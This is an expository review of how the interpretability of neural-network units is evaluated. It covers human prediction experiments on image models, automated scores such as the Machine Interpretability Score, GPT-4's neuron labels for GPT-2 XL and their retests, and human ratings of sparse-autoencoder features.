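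The squares were also too large to show whether a unit responds to a dog's eye or to its whole face, which is the question Zimmermann and colleagues use to introduce their study. A square that covers 16% of the picture can easily hide the entire head. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) asked participants for a more precise prediction. Participants saw a feature visualization and maps of the image areas that matter to an SAE feature, and had to predict where in a new image the feature would activate. They did this less well for features from models trained without labels, and from large general-purpose models, than for features from models trained on labeled images.

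## Nine image models and harder queries

The image-matching experiments of 2020 and 2021 tested units from a single network, Inception v1. By 2023 that network was almost ten years old, and researchers had built much larger and more accurate ones. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the whole-photograph task with nine networks to test whether people can predict the units of newer networks any better. They also made the task harder for two of the networks by choosing less extreme queries.

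They had two reasons to expect an improvement. A larger network has more units, so it may have less need for superposition, in which each unit helps represent several things. Networks trained on more data also tend to make decisions more like people's, perhaps because both rely on the same properties of an image.

### The networks and the crowdworkers

The team chose networks that allowed four comparisons:

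| What differs | Networks |
|---|---|
| Size | From Inception v1, with 6.8 million trained numbers, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million |
| Design | Deeper, wider and differently built networks, including ViT-B, a vision transformer |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, against CLIP versions of both trained on 400 million images with captions |
| Robustness | ResNet-50 against a version trained to withstand tiny changes designed to fool a network |

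They drew about 84 units from each network, 767 in all. They chose each unit by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it, because late layers usually contain more units and would otherwise have dominated the sample.

Participants again saw nine strong and nine weak references and chose between two query photographs. The photographs came from ImageNet's training set of about 1.28 million images. The team took the natural references from the 180 images at each end of a unit's ranking and the queries from the next 20. The strong query was therefore always among the top 0.02%, compared with the top 0.2% in 2020.

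For each network and kind of reference, 63 people answered 40 questions each, which gives 30 answers for each of 84 units. Three people answered each version of a question, so each unit's 30 answers cover ten different pairs of queries.

More than 1,900 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the team collected 133,310 answers, of which it kept 76,000. Most of the rest came from people who failed a check, for example by missing two of five obvious questions or finishing in less than 135 seconds. Another 10,570 answers were unusable only because the person had already taken part. The results therefore describe attentive people, but the same checks applied to every network. The team published all the answers, including the rejected ones, as a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability.

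### Similar scores for every network

With photographs as references, people chose correctly in about 80% of trials for each of the nine networks. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant, and the newest designs, ViT and ConvNeXt, scored below Inception v1. The networks' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs ranged from about 60% to 85%, but it had no visible relation to how well people did in these trials.

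Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units so that they could detect a difference of ten percentage points between two networks, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. They could have missed differences of a few points. The study is therefore good evidence that making networks larger does not make their units much easier to predict, but weaker evidence that it makes no difference at all.

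Photographs helped more than synthetic images (feature visualizations) in all seven networks where the team compared them. The team left out the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make feature visualizations for them. The usual settings for making these images suited Inception v1, so the team adjusted them for each unit, making the images as varied as possible while requiring them to activate the unit at least as strongly as any photograph. This makes it less likely that synthetic images did worse merely because of unsuitable settings.

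The robust ResNet-50, which is less sensitive to the noise that gradient ascent tends to produce, was the best case for synthetic images. People did significantly better with its synthetic images than with those from the ordinary ResNet-50, but they still did much better with photographs. They also had a better sense of when they were right if they saw photographs. With photographs, confident answers were more often correct than hesitant ones for almost all the networks, but with synthetic images this held for two networks at most.

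People's accuracy varied far more between units within a network than between networks, and the team found little that explained this. Units that rarely fire were not consistently easier to predict. The correlation between people's accuracy and the share of images on which a unit stays silent ranged from −0.10 to 0.40 across the nine networks and was below 0.2 in six of them. Such units might be easier to predict if they respond to something specific, which is also a reason to hope that SAE features are easy to label. Layer depth clearly mattered only in the two CLIP networks, where people predicted units in later layers more accurately.

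### Queries closer to the middle

A score of 80% on the most extreme photographs doesn't show how well people can predict a unit's activation on more ordinary ones. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, the team replaced the queries with images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation. An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of images do. The reference images, which serve as the explanation, stayed the same.

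The move to the 99th percentile is a big step in rank, though the team describe it as making the task only slightly more difficult. The table shows where the strong query falls among 1.28 million photographs. It also shows how far apart the two queries would be for a hypothetical unit whose activations follow a bell curve, if the weak query is as far below the middle as the strong one is above it.

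| Queries | Rank of the strong query | Distance between queries, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Most extreme | 181–200 | 7.2 |
| 99th percentile | about 12,800 | 4.7 |
| 95th percentile | about 64,000 | 3.3 |
| 85th percentile | about 192,000 | 2.1 |

Accuracy fell as the queries became less extreme. Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the average accuracies without listing them, and called even the first drop, when queries moved to the 99th percentile, drastic. They tested synthetic references at only one harder level, for ResNet-50, and people did little better than guessing. The team mistakenly did not use the same units at every level, but accuracy fell just as quickly on the 63 units that the levels shared.

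People did worse on the harder queries for almost every unit. The size of the drop depended little on how well they had done on the easy queries, so a unit that people predict almost perfectly on the most extreme images may be among the hardest to predict on other images. The 92% from the 2020 experiment is therefore limited as a measure of how well people understand a unit, because a network uses the unit's activation on every image, not only on the most extreme ones.

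Some of the fall was unavoidable because close activations are harder to tell apart, even for someone who understands the unit well. No participant had perfect knowledge of a unit, so the experiment cannot separate this effect from gaps in what the references show.

### Was the harder task fair?

The team considered the objection that participants might have no way to know the answer to some harder queries. If a unit responds very strongly to one kind of image and moderately to another, the strong references would all show the first kind, while the harder queries might show the second.

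Zimmermann and colleagues replied that such a unit's activations should form separate peaks, one for each kind of image. They plotted the activations of 15 random units, and each plot had a single peak that tapered off smoothly. They concluded that the easy and harder queries probably reflect the same kind of behavior.

These plots are limited evidence, partly because the 15 units came from Inception v1, while the harder task used two other networks. Overlapping groups of images can also produce a single peak. For example, two bell curves of equal height and width merge into one peak if their centers are no more than two standard deviations apart. The plots are evidence against widely separated groups, but a unit could still respond to different things at different strengths.

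If some units do behave this way, the task was unfair to participants, who had no way to know this, but it still tested the explanation fairly. Researchers usually show people a unit's top examples to teach them what the unit does, and the examples fail at this if they omit everything the unit does at moderate strength.

### Replacing people with a measure of similarity

The nine-model study cost about $12,000. Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception v1 alone would have taken more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. The team published their data partly so that others could look for a cheaper substitute for human participants.

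Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, wrote a program that does the task. It uses LPIPS, which measures how similar two images look by comparing the activations they produce in an image network. The program chooses the query that is most similar to any one of the nine strong references. For units in ResNet-50, they measured how well its choices agreed with people's on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was highest in the early layers, where it reached 0.71, and lower in later ones.

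The program often answered nearly every question correctly, so its scores differed little between units. Klindt and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a simpler measure, the average similarity among a unit's top five images. This takes little compute, but it doesn't involve predicting the unit's response to a new input. A unit whose top five images all show fire engines would score high even if it also fired, slightly less strongly, on tomatoes.

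Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, kept the prediction task and used a better measure of similarity. They call the result the Machine Interpretability Score. For each pair of queries, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Measure the similarity *f* between each query and each reference with DreamSim. This system turns an image into a list of numbers using several image networks, which its developers adjusted to match people's judgments of similarity. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists.
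2. Average the nine similarities between a query *q* and the strong references to get *s*(*q*, strong). Do the same with the weak references to get *s*(*q*, weak).
3. Subtract the second from the first: Δ(*q*) = *s*(*q*, strong) − *s*(*q*, weak). This is positive if the query looks more like the strong references.
4. Subtract the result for the weak query from the result for the strong one, and turn the difference into a probability of answering correctly:

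*p* = σ(*α* [Δ(strong query) − Δ(weak query)]), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the two queries resemble the references equally, the difference is zero and *p* is 50%. The constant *α* determines how quickly *p* moves away from 50% as the difference grows. The unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 pairs of queries.

As an invented example, suppose the strong query's average similarity is 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, and the weak query's averages are 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ is 0.30 for the strong query and −0.10 for the weak one, a difference of 0.40.

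The next step depends on *α*, which the team gives as 0.16. They chose the value using 5% of the units in the dataset, so that the scores cover about the same range as people's accuracy. The formula multiplies by *α*, but multiplying by 0.16 cannot produce the average scores of 99% that the team reports for some groups of units. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the difference can never exceed 4, and the highest possible score would be σ(0.16 × 4), or about 65%. If the formula divided by 0.16 instead, a difference of 0.74 would be enough for 99%, so 0.16 is probably a divisor. In the example, dividing gives 92% and multiplying gives 52%.

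### How closely the score follows people

Across the units in the nine-model dataset, the correlation between the score and people's accuracy was 0.80. Even a perfect score could not have reached 1, because each unit has only about 30 human answers. If people's true accuracy on a unit is 80%, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about seven percentage points by chance. The team simulated new sets of 30 answers and estimated that this noise limits the correlation to about 0.82. When LPIPS, an older similarity measure, replaced DreamSim, the correlation was only about 0.5, so the choice of measure matters a lot for single units.

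When the team averaged over all the units of a network, the correlation rose to 0.98, but LPIPS also reached 0.98 on averages, even though it was much worse at telling units apart. The correlation also covers 14 conditions, because the dataset includes several settings for two of the nine networks, presumably the easy and harder queries for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version. If so, much of the correlation reflects the difference between easy and hard queries, since the nine networks scored about the same.

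A more convincing test used units that people had not yet been tested on. The team computed the score for every such unit in Inception v1 and ResNet-50, then picked the 42 highest and 42 lowest in each network. The highest averaged 0.99, and the lowest averaged 0.63 in Inception v1 and 0.59 in ResNet-50. The 236 people who did the task with these units were most accurate on the highest-scoring units and least accurate on the lowest-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation between score and accuracy over the new units was 0.85, though choosing units from the two ends of the range helped raise it.

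The program only measures how much pictures look alike. It has no information about what a unit computes and does not infer what the unit responds to. Its measurements predict people's accuracy almost as well as the noise allows, so people may also rely largely on resemblance. That would fit the 2020 experiment, in which participants often chose correctly without being able to say what the references had in common. A high score therefore shows that someone could match a unit's strongest images, but not necessarily that they could write a correct label for it.

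Like the test with 236 people, the score is defined using the most extreme queries. Zimmermann and colleagues note that it can also be computed with milder queries, and they ranked networks that way too. But people's accuracy on extreme queries was a poor guide to which units they would still judge accurately on harder ones. A score that predicts accuracy on extreme queries may be just as poor a guide to a unit's ordinary activations.

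### Scores for 835 networks

The team computed the score for more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and Inception v1 had the highest. The most predictable units scored about the same in every network, so the networks differed mainly in their least predictable units. In some networks, a separate group of units scored just above 0.5, which means their top images have almost nothing visible in common.

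More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. The nine-model study had found no such relation for photographs, but nine networks are too few to reliably detect a correlation of this size.

The same pattern appeared as a single network learned. The team trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and recalculated the score after each of 100 passes through the data. The score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined as the network became more accurate. The team suggests that the network begins with simple detectors for colors and shapes, which people recognize easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

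The score was above chance even before training, when the network's weights were still random. The top images of these untrained units mostly shared a color, and a person could predict such units fairly well. Predictability alone is therefore not evidence that a unit represents something the network has learned.

Zimmermann and colleagues also made a first comparison between the original units of an image network and features from two kinds of SAE, and found no systematic difference. Klindt and colleagues got a different result. They grouped similar activation patterns to find directions that combine several neurons. In an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on a collection of small images, their program predicted these directions more accurately than single neurons, for both easy and harder queries. The two studies used different networks, methods of finding features and measures of similarity,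 so it remains unclear whether features are easier to predict from top images than neurons are.

### A task that separates networks more clearly

In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) criticize the two-query task because it becomes trivial when the queries show very different things. So they asked people to locate SAE features in new images, as in their other 2026 study. People clicked on a spot and scored higher the more important that spot was to the feature. Chance was 50%.

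The study compared features from three vision transformers and analyzed answers from 119 people. The median score was 71.2% for DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and 78.1% for its successor, DINOv3. A version of DINOv2 that other researchers had trained further on people's judgments of image similarity reached 86.8%, significantly more than either. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 77%, compared with 84% for the original DINOv2. The further-trained version's features also covered smaller and more consistent areas, which may have made them easier to point to.

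In the other study, Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers, which scored from 71% to 86%. ViT-B trained on labeled images scored highest, although the same kind of network had scored below Inception v1 in the nine-model study. The correlation between a network's accuracy and its score was −0.48, close to the figure for 835 networks, but with only six networks it was not significant (*p* = 0.33). Networks can differ clearly in how well people locate their features, even though nine networks had scored about the same when people only had to choose between two photographs.

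## Written labels for language-model neurons: OpenAI's 2023 method and its retest

People in the image experiments could often choose the right photograph without being able to say what the reference images had in common, but writing a label requires putting that into words. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, write labels for neurons and predict activations from those labels. They did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model from 2019 with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each.

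### Labeling, simulating and scoring

OpenAI's method starts by writing a label for each neuron. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's team ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and recorded how strongly every neuron activated on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, formatted as a list of tokens with each token's activation beside it on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.

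The second step is simulation. GPT-4 uses only the label to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some new excerpts, again from 0 to 10. The third step is to calculate the label's score, which is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Suppose GPT-4 has labeled a neuron "words for movement on foot", and the new text is "She ran home and danced all night."

| Token | She | ran | home | and | danced | all | night | . |
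|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows have an average of 2. For each token, one subtracts 2 from the true activation and from the prediction, and multiplies the two results. These products add up to 76. The squared differences from the average add up to 104 for the true activations and 72 for the predictions, so the correlation is

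76 ÷ √(104 × 72) ≈ 0.88

The score is high even though the predictions rank "ran" above "danced", because both words stand out from the rest. If the neuron had fired only on "danced", the same predictions would have scored 0.50. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, since correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. GPT-2 XL does have a neuron that responds to words such as "walked", "danced" and "tiptoed". A real score is calculated across several excerpts, usually ten, or 640 tokens.

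### Top examples and random text

The team scored labels on two mixes of text. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), random-only scoring uses five random excerpts, and top-and-random scoring uses five random excerpts and five that activate the neuron very strongly.

Random text is closer to what the neuron usually processes, but a small sample of it may contain nothing the neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one token in 10,000. Five excerpts contain 320 tokens, so about 97% of such samples would include no strong activation, and their scores would depend on small fluctuations. Adding top examples guarantees some strong activations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give a second reason for adding them in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple description of everything it does, and top-and-random scoring lets researchers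 check whether the method would work if that problem were solved. Scores were higher on this mix than on random text alone.

However, the score depends heavily on a few extreme excerpts, which may not represent what the neuron usually does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much extreme activations matter in the image network ResNet-50. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's performance changed on each image. The 0.2% of images that most strongly activated a neuron accounted for only about 1.5% of its total effect.

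*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that the mix also lets a predictor score fairly well without a label. On 400 neurons from OpenAI's published data, GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160 on average. A rule that predicts 1 on every token of the five top excerpts and 0 on every other token scored 0.227, and scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 could not have followed this rule directly, because it was not told which excerpts were the top ones, but the rule shows that a predictor can score 0.2 without any information about which words activate the neuron.

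Chen separates the two kinds of success with a formula:

*r* = *r*ᵥᵥ √(1 − *η*²) √(1 − *η̂*²) + *r*ᵦ *η* *η̂*

The first term reflects how well the predictions distinguish tokens within an excerpt, and the second reflects how well they distinguish excerpts from each other. *η*² is the share of the variation in the true activations that lies between excerpts, and *η̂*² is the same share for the predictions. *r*ᵥᵥ is the correlation after subtracting each excerpt's own average, and *r*ᵦ is the correlation between those averages. Across the 400 neurons, *η* averaged 0.288, which is also the highest average score possible if every token in an excerpt gets the same prediction.

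For GPT-4, *r*ᵥᵥ averaged 0.143 and *η̂* averaged 0.296. With these averages, the formula's first term is about 0.13, so most of GPT-4's 0.160 probably came from choosing the right tokens within excerpts, which the rule cannot do. Chen also gave GPT-4's labels to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. Jev scored 0.197 with the right labels and 0.017 when Chen shuffled them among the neurons, so the labels contain some information about the neurons, but not much.

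### Low scores, including for labels written by people

Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), who reused the data in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, report an average score of about 0.15 across GPT-2 XL. Squaring that correlation gives the share of variation that the predictions account for, only about 2%. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a short announcement with the same title as the paper, reports that over 1,000 neurons, less than 1% of the total, scored at least 0.8, and that most of these are not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers, and they fell sharply when the team labeled neurons in larger models.

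The team also paid contractors to write labels. Their labels scored higher than GPT-4's, but the scores were still low, so a better label writer would have helped only somewhat. The low scores may be partly due to the simulation, because GPT-4 was worse than people at predicting activations from a label.

Some neurons are also hard for a person or a model to describe in a few words. Pichat and colleagues list several that the OpenAI team found. One fires on "had", but only in passages about how things might have gone differently. Another fires wherever the next word is likely to be "from", so the words it fires on may have nothing else in common. GPT-4's labels tended to be too broad for such specific neurons. Showing GPT-4 some weaker activations as well as the top ones lowered the scores.

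Two changes raised the scores. In the first, GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its label, then revised the label using the neuron's activations on them. The second replaced single neurons with directions that combine many neurons. The team started from a random direction, had GPT-4 write a label and predict activations from it, adjusted the direction so that its activations matched the predictions better, and repeated the cycle. Atkinson and Feucht report that these directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718 in layer 10, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

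This large difference suggests that the choice of unit was a bigger obstacle than GPT-4's writing. But the procedure looked for directions that score well, so it shows only that some directions in a layer have accurate labels, not that GPT-2 XL uses those directions or that together they cover everything the layer does.

### What people thought of the labels

GPT-4 both wrote the labels and predicted activations from them. Oikarinen and Weng point out that a label could therefore score well by working as a code that only GPT-4 can read. A label could also score well but mislead people if GPT-4 misunderstood a concept in the same way when writing the label and when predicting from it. Bills and colleagues checked for these problems by asking people to evaluate labels, and people preferred the ones with higher scores.

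This is good evidence that the score can separate better labels from worse ones. But an experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that a preferred label may still predict poorly. They compared four new ways of presenting the top examples to the labeling model with OpenAI's original one. Five of the authors then rated the labels from 1 to 5 while looking at each neuron's activations, without knowing which method had produced which label. All the neurons had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data.

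| How the labels were made | Average rating (1–5) | Average simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original presentation | 3.49 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5, best new presentation | 4.31 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4, original presentation | 4.37 | 0.23 |

For GPT-3.5, the same presentation did best on both the ratings and the scores, which agrees with what Bills and colleagues found. But for labels with an average rating of 4.37 out of 5, the simulated activations had an average correlation of only 0.23 with the true ones. Lee and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 for the simulation, and GPT-4 might have made better predictions from the same labels. The ratings and scores also measure different tasks, because the raters only had to judge whether a label fitted activations they could see.

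### New sentences for 300 of the best labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the highest-scoring labels. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total, had a score of at least 0.8, and they picked 300 of these at random. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on text that fits the label, and on no other text.

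To test whether the neuron fires whenever the label fits, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence around each. To test whether it fires only when the label fits, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activate the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the activating words fitted the label. GPT-3.5 is unreliable on spelling because it processes text as tokens instead of letters, so they used a simple program for labels such as "words that start with 'an'". The team checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

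Precision, the share of fitting text that activated the neuron, was 0.64 on average. Recall, the share of activating text that fitted the label, was 0.50. F1 combines the two in a single number that is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 0.50 ÷ (0.64 + 0.50) ≈ 0.56

When the team paired labels with neurons at random, F1 was 0.00. GPT-4's labels were therefore far better than random ones, but the neurons did not activate on about a third of the text that matched their labels, and half of the text that did activate them did not match.

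The mistakes are hard to predict from the labels. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday". One labeled as responding to four-digit years fired on 1959 but not 2003. Another, labeled as responding to color words, fired on "violet" and "pink" but not "magenta", and it fired in a sentence about a woman who opened a bakery.

The recall figure depends partly on the threshold for counting a neuron as firing. GPT-2's neurons rarely output exactly zero, and Huang and colleagues counted any positive activation as firing. A label that described all of a neuron's strong activations could therefore have lower recall because it missed very weak ones. The low threshold can't explain the low precision, since it makes a neuron more likely to count as firing on text that fits the label.

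Within the group of 300, labels with higher simulation scores did not have higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation unlikely. Even so, a researcher could not have found the reliable labels in this group by picking the highest scores.

### How a label can score 0.8 and fail half the time

Huang and colleagues explain the low precision with an imaginary neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers. The five top excerpts all contain "2000", where the label is right. The mistake affects the score only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 10,000 does, the chance is

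1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵ ≈ 0.05%

In the other 99.95% of cases, the label can get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues' test weights "2001" and "2000" equally, so the mistake shows up at once, but it also gives rare words more weight than they have in ordinary text. Their precision of 0.64 measures how well someone could predict the neuron's response to a word that fits the label, not how often the label would be wrong over a page of typical writing.

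Low recall can also go unnoticed because strong activations dominate a correlation. Suppose that, in ten excerpts totaling 640 tokens, a neuron's activation is 10 on ten tokens that fit its label, 3 on ten tokens that do not, and 0 on the rest. Someone who applies the label perfectly predicts 10 on the first ten tokens and 0 everywhere else. The label's recall is only 50%, but the correlation between predicted and actual activations is about 0.96. If the activation on the second ten tokens were 6 instead of 3, the correlation would be 0.86.

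Vague wording in the labels may explain some of the remaining gap. One label reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. If GPT-4 used this label to predict activations only on periods, and GPT-3.5 used it to write test sentences ending in question marks, the label would score well in the first test and badly in the second. More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's data contain the words "related to", which are just as vague. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences, so their result does not rest mainly on such cases, but they doubted that ordinary language is precise enough for labels and suggested something closer to a programming language.

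### Swapping activations between sentences

A label can predict a neuron's activation without showing what the neuron does for the model. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that fires on periods. The neuron might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences.

Bills and colleagues had a second way to score labels that takes the model's output into account, which they called ablation scoring. They replaced a neuron's true activations with the ones GPT-4 had predicted, and measured how much GPT-2 XL's predictions of the next token changed. They compared this with the change from replacing the activations with the neuron's average:

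score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) ÷ (change with average activation)

The ablation score is 1 if the predicted activations work as well as the true ones, and 0 if they work no better than the average activation. The team mostly used correlation instead, because ablation scoring takes a lot of computation and they found correlation to be a reasonable substitute.

Huang and colleagues asked a more demanding question: whether a neuron represents the concept named in its label. In their example, the model should complete the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, then recording its activation on "The year after 2000 is" and inserting that value while the model processes the first prompt should change the answer to 2001.

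They applied this to groups of neurons, since a concept may be spread over many of them. About 80,000 of GPT-4's labels concern numbers, verbs, times or places. For each concept, they wrote two tasks, such as converting miles to kilometers or naming a country's capital. They ranked the neurons in three ways: by the score of the GPT-4 label for the concept, by how selectively the neurons activated on the relevant words in the test prompts, and at random. For each ranking, they then swapped the activations of the top 1% of neurons, the top 6%, and so on up to 100%.

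On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels changed the answer about as often as swapping random ones. The labels did better than chance only for numbers. Swapping neurons chosen by their activations had much more effect. In the first layer, swapping the top 20% of them produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The team found no task in which swapping a single neuron was enough to change the answer.

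The ranking by activations had the advantage of using the test prompts themselves. Its success still shows that some neurons both respond to these concepts and influence the answers. GPT-4's labels mostly failed to identify these neurons. But a label could perfectly predict the activations of a neuron with little influence on the answers, so the causal test does not replace the test on new sentences.

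Later methods mostly label SAE features instead of neurons, and many replace simulation with cheaper yes-or-no questions about whole texts (detection) or highlighted tokens (fuzzing). The research group EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost between $1,300 and $8,500 with its system and about $200,000 with earlier methods.

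## People rating sparse-autoencoder features, and what ratings miss

The simplest way to find out whether people can make sense of SAE features is to show them text that activates a feature and ask how understandable the feature seems. Because raters don't have to predict activations, a feature can get a high rating even if nobody could tell when it will activate next.

### A 14-point rubric

Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they trusted no metric more than human judgment. Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, compared the SAE features of their small language model with its neurons by scoring both without knowing which was which.

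The team felt that their own earlier work had relied too much on top examples. Many neurons that respond to several unrelated things seem to respond to only one if a rater sees just the strongest activations. They therefore divided each unit's range, from zero to its highest activation, into 11 equal intervals and sampled text from all of them. Jermyn first settled on an interpretation of the unit, using text from every interval and the output tokens that the unit makes more likely. He then scored individual intervals on five items:

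| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the output tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| Whether output tokens that don't fit have clearly different effect sizes from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, not 15, because the fourth item applies only if some output tokens don't fit.

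Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, meaning he could not form any interpretation of the typical neuron. The team considered anything scoring above 8 quite interpretable. Text from the higher intervals fitted the interpretations better than text from the lower ones. The team suggests this could happen if an SAE learns a direction slightly different from the ideal one.

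A gap of 12 points is strong evidence that the features made more sense to Jermyn than the neurons did, but weaker evidence that anyone could predict the features' activations. Jermyn saw the text before choosing an interpretation and could fit the wording to it. Only five of the 14 points depend directly on the activating tokens. The rubric also has no item for text that fits the interpretation but doesn't activate the unit, so a feature that fired on only half of all Arabic text could score as high as one that fired on all of it.

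The team also ran a prediction test. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a label for each unit and used it to predict activations on 540 unseen tokens, half of them from text sampled across the activation range. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. Ratings and predictions therefore agree when comparing groups as different as features and neurons, but this doesn't show that people can tell which features within an SAE are more predictable.

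### Yes, maybe or no

Ratings are less informative when the groups being compared are similar. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested a new kind of SAE. In a basic SAE, the penalty that keeps most features inactive also makes the active ones too weak. A gated SAE computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and the penalty affects only the first computation. This made reconstructions more accurate, and the team wanted to check that the features were still understandable.

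Five people rated 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven people rated 192 from Gemma-7B. The features appeared in random order, and the raters did not know which kind of SAE each came from. For each feature, they decided whether some explanation fitted its behavior, especially its top examples, and if so, wrote it down. They then rated whether the feature was interpretable as "Yes", "Maybe" or "No".

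The team scored these answers as 2, 1 and 0, and compared 171 pairs of features. Each pair had one feature from a gated SAE and one from a basic SAE, matched by rater, model, layer and part of the layer. Gated features scored 0.13 points higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26, *p* = 0.06). The team concluded that gated features are at least comparable to basic ones, but could not say they are better.

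The raters also seemed to differ in how readily they called a feature interpretable, though the evidence for this was weak. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took this apparent difference as a sign that such ratings are still quite subjective. Each feature had only one rater, so the study can't show how often two people would agree.

*Jumping Ahead* (2024), a follow-up on another new design, used examples from the full range of activations instead of concentrating on the strongest. Five raters gave 405 ratings of whether a feature responds mostly to one thing, and the three kinds of SAE in the study scored about the same. The team also had a language model, Gemini Flash, label 1,000 features from each SAE and predict their activations. On average, predicted and actual activations correlated slightly better for the newest design than for gated SAEs, though the correlation varied a lot among features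 from the same kind of SAE. The test was lenient because Gemini made its predictions on the same text it had used to write the labels, with the activations hidden.

### Rating the link between input and output

In a more recent study, *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had people rate a property of features that activation prediction leaves out. They built a program that writes three descriptions of each SAE feature. The first covers the text that activates the feature, and the second the tokens that become more likely when someone raises its activation. The third, which they call the functional interpretation, explains how the other two are connected. For example, one feature responds to text about tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia.

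Two researchers with SAE experience independently rated 40 of these sets of descriptions without seeing the program's own scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how well the input and output descriptions fitted and how plausible the functional interpretation was. Their plausibility ratings had a rank correlation of 0.865. For 37 of the 40 features (92.5%), they agreed on whether the interpretation deserved at least a 4. The reported kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.826, which implies that they would have agreed about 57% of the time by chance. A language model that judged the same interpretations had rank correlations of 0.809 and 0.777 with the two researchers.

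These results show that experienced people can rate plausibility consistently, and that a model can imitate their ratings well. But two people can agree on a convincing explanation that is wrong, and a plausible link between input and output is little help in predicting when the feature will activate.

Liu and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "progress" and related words and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". Both descriptions are well supported, but there is no visible link between them. Someone could predict the feature's activations accurately and still give its functional interpretation a low rating. On average, descriptions of what activates a feature were most accurate in the first layer the team tested, while the language-model judge scored functional interpretations highest in the last.

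### A pattern that changes with the dataset

Raters can also agree on a pattern that exists only in the collection of text they saw. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this with neurons of BERT, a language model from Google. BERT's final layer can summarize a sentence as 768 numbers, and the team treated each number as one neuron's activation.

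The questions from the website Quora that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who saw only the Quora questions could have written a clear label and rated it highly, but that label would not have predicted which Wikipedia sentences activated the neuron most.

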